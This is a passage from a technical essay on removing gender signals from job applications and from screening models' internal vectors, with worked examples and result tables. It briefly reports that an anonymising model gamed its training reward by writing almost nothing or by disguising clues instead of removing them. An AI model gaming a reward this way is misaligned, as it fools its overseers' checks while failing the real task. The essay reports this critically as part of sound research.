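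Masking the most revealing words in the residency letters barely changed the scores of two of the three retrained models, which is another reason for caution.

### Neutral rewriting

Alexander and colleagues warn that masking words in letters may make them ungrammatical and hard for people to follow, so masking suits automated evaluation better than human readers. Neutral rewriting avoids this problem by replacing each revealing word with a more general one, such as "spouse" for "husband".

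Replacing a word keeps the text readable, but the new word can itself become a clue, as "performer" did in Saran and George's biographies and *Fachkraft* did in the German résumés that Leininger and colleagues studied. Using one term for a group of synonyms helps only if that term is equally common for both genders. If writers mention a spouse more often in women's biographies, the editor would have to delete the mention from every biography or add one to those that lack it.

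Many people already ask language models to improve their writing, which might smooth out differences between women and men. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase texts whose authors' traits were known, including 710 texts for gender. Classifiers trained on the original texts had an average F1 score of 0.69 on the originals and 0.62 on the rewritten versions, while random guessing scored 0.50. Rewriting therefore removed about a third of the classifiers' advantage over chance.

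Sourati and colleagues kept the original classifiers, and retraining them might have recovered some of the lost third. The classifiers also labelled more of the rewritten texts as written by men, so part of the drop may come from women's texts that now resembled men's. That resemblance might help an applicant who fears discrimination against women, but it doesn't make the wording neutral.

### Rewriting until a model cannot guess

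A language model can remove clues more effectively with feedback on which ones remain. In adversarial anonymisation, one model acts as an attacker and guesses the person's traits, giving its reasons and its confidence. A second model edits the text to remove the clues that the attacker used, and a third may check that the edits preserve the meaning. The cycle stops when the attacker can no longer guess the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

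For the masked biography of Helen Marsh, the attacker might first point to "soprano", which the editor could replace with "sings in a church choir". In the next round the attacker might point to the children's ward, then to "nurse". Once the text describes "a health professional at a hospital", the attacker may have few clues left, but a recruiter who needs a children's nurse may have no reason to read further.

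A prompt reproduced in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) allows the editor to generalise details but not invent them. The editor may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I" or simply "I", but not to "my wife and I". According to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), another system, IncogniText, plants false clues to mislead the attacker. That may be acceptable in an anonymous online comment, but in a job application it would be a false statement about the applicant.

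Sending private text to a commercial model creates a privacy risk of its own. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) therefore presents SEAL, a small model that runs on the user's own computer and does all three jobs: rewriting, guessing and judging. In the last stage of its training, SEAL learns to imitate which rewrites a larger model preferred. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, replaced that stage with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For each text, their model writes eight versions and receives a score for each:

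- privacy = 0.7 × share of traits the attacker can't confidently guess + 0.3 × (1 − attacker's average confidence)
- score = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × usefulness.

Training then makes the better versions more likely. Usefulness is the average of ratings for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented content. A version scores −1 if its usefulness is below 0.55, or if its length is less than half or more than twice that of the original.

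These rules came from failures during training. Without the length limit, the model learned to write almost nothing, which hides every trait. When the reward penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues instead of removing them. The attacker used in training then guessed wrong, but a stronger attacker recovered the information. On a harder set of texts, it identified 43% of traits under this reward, compared with 38% under the final one.

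Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested the methods on synthetic online comments labelled with eight traits, including gender. They used GLM-5, a large language model, both to guess the traits and to score how well the edited comments preserved the original meaning. The hard set contains clues that depend more on context. The table gives the share of correct guesses about gender, then the meaning score across all comments, where the original text scores 1.

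| Method | Main set: gender | Main set: meaning | Hard set: gender | Hard set: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 88% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Azure, which deletes names and other identifiers | 82% | 0.94 | 84% | 0.90 |
| Repeated rewriting by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 0.75 | 74% | 0.72 |
| Repeated rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 0.76 | 57% | 0.68 |
| Repeated rewriting by Qwen3 | 62% | 0.87 | 60% | 0.81 |
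| SEAL, most private version | 42% | 0.47 | 62% | 0.45 |
| GRASP, best balance | 42% | 0.61 | 57% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private version | 25% | 0.42 | 50% | 0.36 |

Rewriting hid gender far better than deleting identifiers did, but GLM-5's 25% accuracy is hard to interpret. With two genders, random guessing is right about half the time. If GLM-5 declined to answer for half the comments and guessed at random for the rest, it would be right 25% of the time, and the text would contain no signal that it could use. If it answered every time and was wrong three times out of four, reversing its answers would give 75% accuracy. The overall share of correct guesses can't distinguish these cases, but separate results for women and men could.

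The gender figures are also imprecise. The published fractions are consistent with about 60 comments labelled for gender in the main set and about 42 in the hard set. With so few comments, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 13 to 15 points, so many of the differences between the rewriting methods could be due to chance.

GLM-5 guessed from general knowledge and had no training on rewritten comments. A classifier trained on them could learn the editor's habits, such as writing "partner" more often where the original had "husband" than where it had "wife". *Fachkraft* revealed gender in the German résumés in the same way. These methods may hide gender from a reader who sees a single edited text, but hiding it from an employer's program trained on thousands of edited applications is harder.

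### Swapping gender words in the training data

Another approach edits the texts a model learns from and leaves the applications unchanged. Lu, Wu and colleagues named it counterfactual data augmentation in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). The researcher adds a copy of every training text with the gender words swapped, so "he is a nurse" is added alongside "she is a nurse". Each job then appears equally often with each pronoun, which removes the pattern that would lead the model to link a job to one of them.

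*Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that changing "she" to "he" but leaving the first name "Helen" can produce nonsense. *It's All in the Name* (2019) takes the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender in US records and pairs male names with female names that are similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. If a program swapped a common male name with a rare female name, the rare name would appear mostly in texts about typically male subjects and would become a new clue that the person is a man.

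Swapping does weaken stereotypes tied to explicit markers. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in training documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. The resulting language models differed less in accuracy between sentences that fitted the stereotype and sentences that contradicted it.

Implicit gender markers are unaffected because both copies contain them. In the earlier example of surgeons and other physicians, a mention of family appeared in 13% of surgeons' biographies and 20% of other physicians'. Adding a swapped copy of every biography doubles both counts and leaves both percentages the same. In general, if *w* stands for everything in a text except its explicit gender markers,

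P(job | w) after swapping = P(job | w) before swapping.

The classifier can still use mentions of family to tell the two jobs apart, and it will still recognise female surgeons less often than male surgeons if more of the women's texts mention family.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, confirmed this on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. For each occupation, they measured how much a model's rate of recognising the occupation changes when the same biographies have female rather than male gender words. They also measured the true positive rate gap between real women and real men. Training on swapped copies reduced the first gap to nearly zero in every occupation but did not significantly reduce the second.

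They also built a word-count model in which they could set the weights of the gender words. With those weights at zero, the first gap disappeared, but most occupations still had a gap between real women and men. A developer who tests only by swapping pronouns would therefore pass a model that still treats women's and men's actual biographies differently. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in specialty, which editing gender words can't change.

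*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) found something similar earlier. The average true positive rate gap on the biographies was about 0.10 whether or not the underlying language model had learned from swapped text. Deleting the gender words from the biographies reduced the gap to 0.066. The comparison slightly favours deletion, because deletion changed the biographies used for the task, while swapping changed the text used earlier to train the language model.

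Chen and colleagues got better results by also balancing the data, for instance by discarding biographies of the more common gender. This reduced both gaps, and adding swapped copies to a resampled training set reduced the gap between real women and men by a further 11% to 16%. Balancing works on implicit markers because a clue to gender no longer helps tell two jobs apart once women make up the same share of both. Discarding biographies lowered accuracy by about 0.7%.

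### What editing removes besides gender

Removing a clue to someone's gender usually removes a fact about them too. Saran and George point out that deleting "world war" from an obituary removes part of the person's history. That loss is hard to justify because an obituary exists to record that history.

Masking words in a letter leaves gaps that show readers something is missing, but fluent rewriting can make lost meaning and invented details harder to notice. At GRASP's most private setting, the rewritten comments on the main set scored 0.98 for readability but only 0.42 for preserved meaning. Their score for absence of invented content fell from 1 to 0.65.

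Defenders of editing can reply that recruiters need only the content relevant to the job, and don't need to know, for example, that an applicant sings soprano. Parasurama and Sedoc make a similar distinction between job-relevant content and irrelevant proxies such as hobbies and writing style. Their screening results partly support it, since they could remove thousands of gendered words before the model's predictions got worse.

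The reply is weaker when a fact is both relevant and gendered. It is doubtful that keeping only a handful of skills and keywords would remove gendered information, although Parasurama and Sedoc write that it certainly would. Matching women and men on skills, education and experience lowered the AUC only from 0.88 to 0.85, which suggests that these qualifications contain some gender information. *TaCo* (2023) calculates that occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy in the *Bias in Bios* collection. No edit can bring the best possible classifier below that accuracy while leaving every person's occupation recognisable.

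Deciding what is relevant is also difficult. If an employer defines relevance as whatever predicts past callbacks, the definition includes any preference the recruiters had for men. It would be safer to list the requirements before anyone sees the applications. *Look Twice before You Leap* describes RUPTA, a system that judges rewritten text by its usefulness for a specific task, such as identifying someone's occupation. An employer could adapt this to check whether a rewrite still shows that the applicant meets each requirement. The editor could then remove "soprano" but would have to keep the experience on a children's ward if the job required it.

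Recommendation letters are harder to divide this way. In the residency letters, "humanitarian" was among the words that pointed to women, and "combat" was among those that pointed to men. Both may describe work that prepared an applicant for a stressful medical specialty. Alexander and colleagues argue that neutralising such words would hide applicants' good qualities and important experiences, particularly those of people from marginalised groups. They suggest using the classifier's findings to alert reviewers to heavily gendered letters. This would leave the text intact but rely on reviewers to discount the wording.

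Deleting gendered phrases can also remove more information about some applicants than others. If one applicant has led a women's engineering society and another has led a general one, deletion removes only the first applicant's leadership experience. Changing "women's engineering society" to "engineering society" would keep the evidence of leadership, but not of supporting other women in the field.

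## Removing gender from a model's internal representation

A developer who runs a screening model can leave the mention of the women's engineering society in the text and instead edit the numbers the model computes from that text. This approach, called concept erasure, is meant to remove gender from those numbers and keep all the other information about the applicant.

### How gender appears in a vector

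A language model starts with a vector for every word or piece of a word and updates these vectors layer by layer to reflect the surrounding text. To get a single vector for a whole biography, researchers usually take BERT's final vector for a marker at the start of the text, or average the final vectors of all the words. A classifier then predicts the person's occupation from that vector alone.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If some set of weights gives women's biographies higher totals than men's, the classifier can predict gender from the vector.

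Suppose a model summarised each biography in two numbers. The first is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. The second, which reflects writing style, is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The collection has 40 female nurses, 10 male nurses, 10 female surgeons and 40 male surgeons, so the average woman is at (0.6, 1) and the average man at (−0.6, −1). The style number always identifies gender, and the job number does so 80% of the time, because 80 of the 100 people are female nurses or male surgeons. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and many of them carry a little information about both job and gender.

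### Subtracting a gender direction

Early work edited word vectors, which stay the same for each word in every context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied vectors of 300 numbers learned from Google News articles in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). Differences between these vectors reflect relationships between words, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

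Bolukbasi and colleagues used the difference between "she" and "he" as a gender direction and measured how far each occupation lay along it. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protégé" at the male end. Their remedy was to subtract the part of each word's vector that lies along the gender direction:

w′ = w − (w · g) g,

where g is a vector of length 1 in that direction, and w · g multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. They left words such as "mother" and "queen" gendered.

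In the two-number example, if g is the style axis (0, 1), the subtraction sets everyone's style number to zero. The job number is unchanged and still predicts gender correctly for 80 people in 100.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had identified this problem and called it indirect bias. In their word embedding, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounts for 67% of the association between "receptionist" and "softball", compared with −1% for "pitcher", which is a softball position.

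Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this indirect bias survives the subtraction. They used the original vectors to pick the 500 most female and 500 most male words, excluding words such as "father", then clustered the 1,000 debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words identified the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. A second debiasing method, which concentrates gender in one number during training so that users can drop it, did no better overall. Its clusters matched the original gender 85.6% of the time, and the classifier was 96.5% accurate.

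Subtracting one direction hardly changes the distances between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The percentages don't describe ordinary vocabulary because the tests used only the most gendered words, but these words are the most likely to act as implicit gender markers in a résumé. On Parasurama and Sedoc's résumés, debiased word vectors lowered the AUC for predicting gender only from 0.68 to 0.67.

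### Training against an adversary

Another early approach is adversarial training, which Field and Tsvetkov used on Facebook comments. Here the adversary tries to predict gender from the vector, while the rest of the model learns to minimise

job error − λ × adversary's gender error,

where a larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that the adversary's accuracy at predicting writers' demographic traits fell to chance during training. But when they froze the vectors and trained a new classifier on them, it predicted those traits with accuracy substantially above chance. This happened across several tasks, traits and datasets.

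A new classifier can detect gender that the adversary misses, likely because the new classifier trains on fixed vectors, while the adversary trains on vectors that keep changing, which lets the model evade it by changing how they encode gender. An audit that relies on the adversary's score would therefore pass vectors that still reveal gender.

### From repeated projection to LEACE

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the subtraction until nothing is left to find. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction given by its weights w, and trains another on what remains. Each round multiplies the vectors by

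P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw),

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. A single round isn't enough, because several directions can each carry part of the gender signal.

Repeated rounds of INLP can remove far more than gender. In the two-number example, the first classifier relies on the style number, so INLP deletes it. The second relies on the job number, so INLP deletes that too, leaving nothing to predict anyone's job from. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the average vectors for women and men, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other relationships between words less.

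*LEACE* supplied the theory. It proves that three conditions are equivalent:

- Women's and men's vectors have the same average.
- Every number in the vector has zero covariance with the gender label.
- No linear predictor of gender has a lower expected loss than the best constant answer, for any convex loss.

Convex losses include squared error and the loss that logistic regression minimises. LEACE is the linear edit that meets these conditions while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. For a two-way label, its formula amounts to

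r(x) = x − c × (ĝ(x) − ḡ) / Var(ĝ),

where ĝ(x) is the gender that a linear regression predicts from the vector x, ḡ is the average label and c is the covariance between the vector and the label. Every vector moves along the line that joins the two groups' averages, and it moves further the more confidently the regression predicts its gender.

The example labels women 1 and men 0, so c is (0.3, 0.5) and the regression predicts 0.5 + 0.5 × style. LEACE therefore subtracts (0.6, 1) from every woman's vector and adds it to every man's. The last column of the table shows a variant that erases gender within each job.

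| Group | People | Original | After LEACE | Erased within jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| Male nurses | 10 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| Female surgeons | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |
| Male surgeons | 40 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |

After LEACE, both genders average (0, 0), and a logistic regression would give everyone a 50% probability of being a woman.

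### What the linear guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only convex losses, which do not include accuracy. In the example, the linear rule "woman if the first number is positive" is still right for 80 people in 100, because it picks out the nurses. Logistic regression would never produce this rule, because the rule's few errors, on male nurses and female surgeons, lie far from the boundary and add as much loss as the correct guesses remove.

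The nonlinear rule "woman if the first number is between 0 and 1, or below −1" does better still and is right for all 100. LEACE has made the two groups' averages equal, but their numbers are still distributed differently.

The guarantee also covers only the texts used to fit the eraser. In new texts the averages will differ slightly, though less when the fitting set is large relative to the length of the vectors. *LEACE* notes that the removed information can reappear in later processing. If a logistic regression turns erased vectors into probabilities for several occupations, a second classifier that receives those probabilities may recover gender from them. An employer who feeds predicted occupations into a ranking program would create this arrangement.

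On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender classifiers on BERT vectors to chance. The effect on occupation predictions depended on whether the researchers retrained the occupation classifier:

| Vectors and occupation classifier | Occupation accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased vectors, before refitting | 77.3% | 0.084 |
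| Erased vectors, after refitting | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The gap is the root-mean-square gap across occupations. Before refitting, erasure cut it by more than half and lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.87 to 0.39. Refitting undid about two-thirds of the reduction, bringing the gap to 0.158. This is the more realistic figure because developers normally train a classifier on the vectors they intend to use.

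### Gender within a single job

LEACE also has a different goal from complete masking, which requires that a text reveal nothing about gender once the reader knows the job. LEACE instead equalises women and men over the whole collection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two jobs have different shares of women, no method can achieve both goals in the linear sense and still leave the jobs with different average vectors.

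The example shows why. The first number after LEACE works as a "nurse" score, and nurses score 2 points higher than surgeons of the same gender. Since 80% of the women are nurses and only 20% of the men, women would have the higher average score unless something offset the difference. LEACE offsets it by lowering women's scores relative to men's in the same job by

(0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2.

A female nurse therefore scores 0.4 and a male nurse 1.6. The eraser has made the typical nurse look less like a nurse, and anyone who knows the person's job can tell their gender perfectly from the score.

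Even a perfect nonlinear eraser can fail in this way. Suppose that job and gender are unrelated, that there are as many surgeons as nurses, and that the erased vector is a single number, 1 for female surgeons and male nurses and 0 for everyone else. A recruiter cannot infer an applicant's gender from the number alone, but a recruiter who knows that the applicant is a nurse can, because 1 then means male and 0 means female.

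TC-LEACE, a variant proposed by He and colleagues, removes only the differences between groups within each job. In the last column of the earlier table, all nurses share one vector and all surgeons another, so gender can be inferred only from the job. Fitting this eraser requires job and gender labels, but applying it to new text requires neither.

The researchers tested TC-LEACE on images. After ordinary LEACE, the sensitive attribute was still readable within task groups in all four vision models, across 85 pairs of facial attributes. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, TC-LEACE recovered most of the task performance lost under LEACE and kept leakage within a preset margin of LEACE's. The proof also applies to text, but how much the method would help with biographies is unknown.

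Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to protect the task by adding a second condition. Their projection P, called SPLICE, must satisfy

P × Cov(x, gender) = 0 and P × Cov(x, job) = Cov(x, job).

In the example, SPLICE would stretch the line that LEACE leaves until the average nurse is back at 1, putting female nurses at 0.625 and male nurses at 2.5. Everyone stays in the same order, so a newly trained classifier would do no better than after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after any two projections that remove the same directions.

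The choice does matter when the developer keeps the old classifier or uses such a penalty. In a test on recognising professors from their biographies, SPLICE kept more accuracy than LEACE as the link between gender and the label grew stronger, including for the group on which the classifier was least accurate.

They also edited the last layer of Llama models and measured how strongly an occupation's stereotype and its literal gender (as in "waitress") influenced the choice between "he" and "she". In Llama 3 8B, each extra point on a scale of male stereotypes originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 4.0. Both erasers reduced this factor to below 1. The influence of literal gender fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLICE. But in the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE raised this influence well above its original level, so keeping the covariance does not keep the model's behaviour unchanged.

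### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

Hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers requires making the two groups' whole distributions alike, which is much harder than matching averages. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that in controlled settings, existing methods either revealed a significant amount about the concept or destroyed all the other information.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a projection called LEOPARD that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and discards the rest. It picks the dimensions that minimise

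average k(woman, woman) + average k(man, man) − 2 × average k(woman, man),

where k is a measure of similarity that falls towards zero as two vectors move apart. If women's vectors resemble men's as much as they resemble one another's, the total is zero. The version in the table applies LEACE first. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods.

| Vectors from BERT | Gender recovered | Occupation accuracy | True positive rate gap | Correlation with share of women |
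|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.156 | 0.84 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.31 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.09 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.01 |

Random guessing recovers gender 53.5% of the time, and the nonlinear classifier that Saillenfest and Lemberger used does little better after any of the three methods is applied. However, all three methods lose about a third of the occupation accuracy. Keeping 150 dimensions gave a better balance, with 55.9% accuracy for gender and 65.5% for occupation. With 250 dimensions, occupation accuracy was 70.1% and the gap was 0.106.

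The gaps may have narrowed partly because the classifier became less accurate. If a classifier recognises few of the people in a job, whatever their gender, its recognition rates for women and men can't differ much.

The 54.1% probably also understates the gender signal. Saillenfest and Lemberger added up the differences between the shares of women and of men that the classifier assigned to each occupation, and the total for the 50-dimension version was 0.29. Somebody who saw only those predicted occupations could guess gender correctly 57% of the time in a balanced sample, by the formula for the highest possible accuracy. The predictions come from the erased vectors, so the vectors must contain at least that much information about gender.

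The starting figure of 99.4% suggests that the biographies still contained names and pronouns, since De-Arteaga and colleagues' best classifier reached only 68.2% on masked text. These experiments therefore measure the removal of explicit and implicit markers together. Erasure might do less damage on text that an editor had already masked, but the experiments didn't test this.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) reduced gender recovery to chance in many small steps. Each step trains a network to lower a measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and gender, then rearranges the result to make the remaining information easier to preserve. The best earlier method they tested left gender recovery 8 points above chance on ordinary BERT vectors and 14 points above chance on vectors from BERT fine-tuned to predict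 occupations.

Those figures are worse than the ones Saillenfest and Lemberger report for the same earlier methods. In their tests, KRaM was only 3 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues tried several nonlinear classifiers and reported the most successful, which may explain the difference, since a stronger classifier can detect gender information that a weaker one misses.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, preserve much more. They train an encoder that compresses each vector x into a code e(x), and a decoder d that rebuilds x from the code and the person's gender. Training minimises

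‖x − d(e(x), gender)‖² + λ × dependence between e(x) and gender.

The decoder receives gender separately, so the code does not have to store it, and the first term penalises the loss of any other information. The table compares occupation accuracy at roughly equal levels of gender recovery. The encoder never uses occupation labels, whereas the higher Obliviator figures generally come from erasing with them and the lower ones from erasing without them.

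| Source of the vectors | Gender recovered | Occupation accuracy, encoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, the encoder lowers accuracy by about 6 points from the original 80%, far less than earlier nonlinear methods did. The Llama result looks best but hides gender least, since gender can still be predicted at almost 10 points above chance.

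The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that everything in a text except gender is statistically independent of gender. Biographies violate this assumption, since according to *TaCo*, occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that small violations did little harm, but they warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

### The price of predictions independent of gender

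When an outcome is more common in one gender than the other, a classifier cannot predict it perfectly from a representation with all gender information removed. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a binary classifier's predictions are independent of gender, its error rates for women and for men add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

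Suppose 60% of the women and 30% of the men in a collection are nurses. A classifier whose predictions are independent of gender must label the same share q of each group as nurses. It is then wrong about at least |q − 0.6| of the women, because the number of people it labels as nurses differs from the real number by that much. For men the minimum is |q − 0.3|. Whatever q is,

|q − 0.6| + |q − 0.3| ≥ 0.3.

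With q at 0.6, the classifier could be right about every woman but would be wrong about at least 30% of men. With q at 0.45, it would be wrong about at least 15% of each group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that at least one group always has an error rate of 15% or more, however good the vectors are.

This bound doesn't apply to LEACE, because LEACE doesn't guarantee that predictions are independent of gender. In the two-number example, the rule "nurse if the first number is positive" still classifies everyone correctly after LEACE, and it labels 80% of women and 20% of men as nurses.

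The bound also doesn't explain most of the accuracy lost to nonlinear erasure on the biographies. The same argument works for 28 occupations if half the sum of the differences in occupational shares replaces the difference in base rates. In a balanced sample, *TaCo*'s 62% would imply a value of 0.24, and therefore an average error of at least 12%. Complete erasure would then allow an occupation accuracy of up to 88%, more than BERT reaches before erasure. The drop to between 51% and 66% must therefore come mainly from the methods and the vectors, which is consistent with the smaller loss with Simai and colleagues' encoder.

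Whether the unavoidable errors matter depends on what the labels record. If 60% of the women really are nurses, labelling some of them as surgeons helps nobody. But if the labels record past callbacks from recruiters who favoured men, some of the predictions counted as errors may correct that bias. A developer who trusts the labels can aim for equal error rates for women and men, which a perfect classifier would achieve even if their base rates differed.

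### Models available only through prompts

All these methods need access to the model's vectors, and adversarial training also needs access to its weights. An employer who uses a commercial chatbot only sends and receives text, so the employer can't apply these methods to it. If the provider also sells text vectors, the employer can erase gender from those and train a separate screening classifier on them, but the chatbot will still work from the unedited text.

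Even with an open model, erasing gender from one vector isn't enough when the model writes its own assessment. The model keeps vectors for every word in the application and combines them again in each layer, so gender can return from a word or layer that the developer didn't edit. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, a procedure that edits every layer in turn. It fits an eraser to the first layer, passes the edited vectors to the next layer, and fits another eraser there. Storing the intermediate vectors took up to 500 gigabytes.

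The only test of concept scrubbing in that work erased parts of speech. Erasing them raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. Scrubbing gender would probably do less damage, because language models depend on grammar far more than on gender. But a model needs gender information to write "she" after a woman's name, so a provider that scrubbed it for recruiters would need a separate version of the model for everyone else.

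## Correcting the decisions instead of hiding gender

Some researchers think hiding gender from a screening program is a poor way to make its decisions fair. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, cite earlier work on the limits of methods that are "unaware" of traits such as gender. They would rather stop a classifier from learning irrelevant links. In their example, coding experience should raise the probability that a biography belongs to a software engineer, but there is no good reason for a mention of softball to lower it. A classifier can meet that standard even if the text makes the person's gender obvious.

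### Why hiding gender may be the wrong target

Thorough word deletion and nonlinear erasure usually destroy job-relevant information along with gender. Hiding gender can also make a fact harder to interpret, because it may mean different things for women and men.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 40 of the women and 10 of the men have a long gap in their work history. Most of the women's gaps are parental leave, which has little to do with ability. Of the applicants with a gap, 55% of the women and 30% of the men would do the job well, compared with 60% of everyone else. A screener using masked résumés rates all 50 people with a gap at 50%, because 25 of them (22 women and 3 men) would do well. If it rejects anyone rated below 52%, it rejects 22 women who would do the job well. A screener given their gender would rate them at 55% and keep them.

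But the informed screener would reject a man who took parental leave and accept a woman with an identical résumé. Asking applicants why they have a gap would solve the problem without using gender.

Other arguments also favour hiding gender. Equal error rates preserve any bias in the records used to define an error. A correction that works on average may also leave individuals worse off. A program could mark down one woman for softball, raise another woman's score without reason, and still recognise women and men equally often. Hiding gender is also possible with human recruiters, since a name can be deleted before they read the application, whereas a penalty can only be added to a program's training.

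### A penalty based on names

Romanov and colleagues add a second term to the quantity that a classifier minimises in training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × name penalty.

The ordinary loss measures how badly the classifier predicts occupations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute the penalty, the researchers turn each person's name into a vector by averaging ready-made word vectors for the first name and the surname. Such vectors reflect the gender, race and age that people associate with a name. For each occupation, the researchers then calculate

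l(job) = average of (p − p̄) × (n − n̄),

where the average covers the people who really have that job. Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct job, n is the name vector, and p̄ and n̄ are their averages within the job. The result is the covariance between the classifier's confidence and each number in the name vector. The penalty is the length of this covariance vector, averaged over all occupations.

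It is easier to see what this does if the name vector is a single number, 1 for women's names and 0 for men's. The covariance is then

l(job) = s × (1 − s) × (average p for women − average p for men),

where s is the share of women in the job. Bringing it to zero makes the classifier equally confident, on average, about women and men in the same job. That is close to removing the true positive rate gap, though not the same, because a person counts as recognised only if the correct job gets the highest probability.

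A weakness of the formula is that it penalizes the same difference in confidence less in occupations with a lopsided gender ratio, which tend to have the largest gaps. In a job with equal numbers of women and men, s × (1 − s) is 0.25. Among surgeons, 14.6% of whom are women in the biographies, it is about 0.125, so the penalty is half as large.

An earlier constraint by Zafar and colleagues also limited a covariance, but it used gender and so required a gender label for everyone. The method of Romanov and colleagues needs only names, and only during training. The finished classifier never receives a name, so it can also help a woman called Alex, even if a program that guessed gender from names might get hers wrong. A second version of the penalty sorts the name vectors into clusters and penalises squared differences in average confidence between clusters. When the researchers made 12 clusters,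 two contained mostly women's names and one mostly men's.

They tested both versions on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, using a simple classifier that records which words are present. The table shows the root-mean-square gender gap across occupations.

| Biographies | No penalty | Covariance, λ = 1 | Covariance, λ = 2 | Clusters, λ = 1 | Clusters, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.165 |
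| Names and pronouns removed | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.112 |

Masking alone reduced the gap by 36%. The best of the four penalties reduced it by 5% on complete biographies and by 4% on masked ones. The classifier's average true positive rate stayed between 77.5% and 78.8%, so neither remedy lowered it much. Each figure is an average of only four training runs, and a change from 0.111 to 0.109 could easily be chance. This evidence favors masking for a developer who has to choose between the two.

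The penalty did work on the training biographies. With clusters and λ = 2, the gap was 0.05 on those biographies and 0.112 on new ones. Romanov and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, since the classifier had a separate weight for each of more than 11,000 words in every occupation and could satisfy the penalty by adjusting to particular people.

The results were much better on census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. With λ = 2, the covariance penalty cut the gender gap from 0.299 to 0.163 and lowered the average true positive rate only from 79.5% to 79.0%. With λ = 6, the gap was 0.046, but the average true positive rate fell by 7.3%. Closing the gap completely would have reduced that rate to 50%, the same as random guessing.

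The census test was easier, however, because the records stated each person's sex outright. The researchers had to invent first names to match the recorded race and sex. The penalty moved the weights for "male" and "female" much closer to zero, which a developer could also have done by deleting those two entries. The test therefore provides little evidence that the method can handle implicit gender markers.

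### Adjusting cut-offs and rankings

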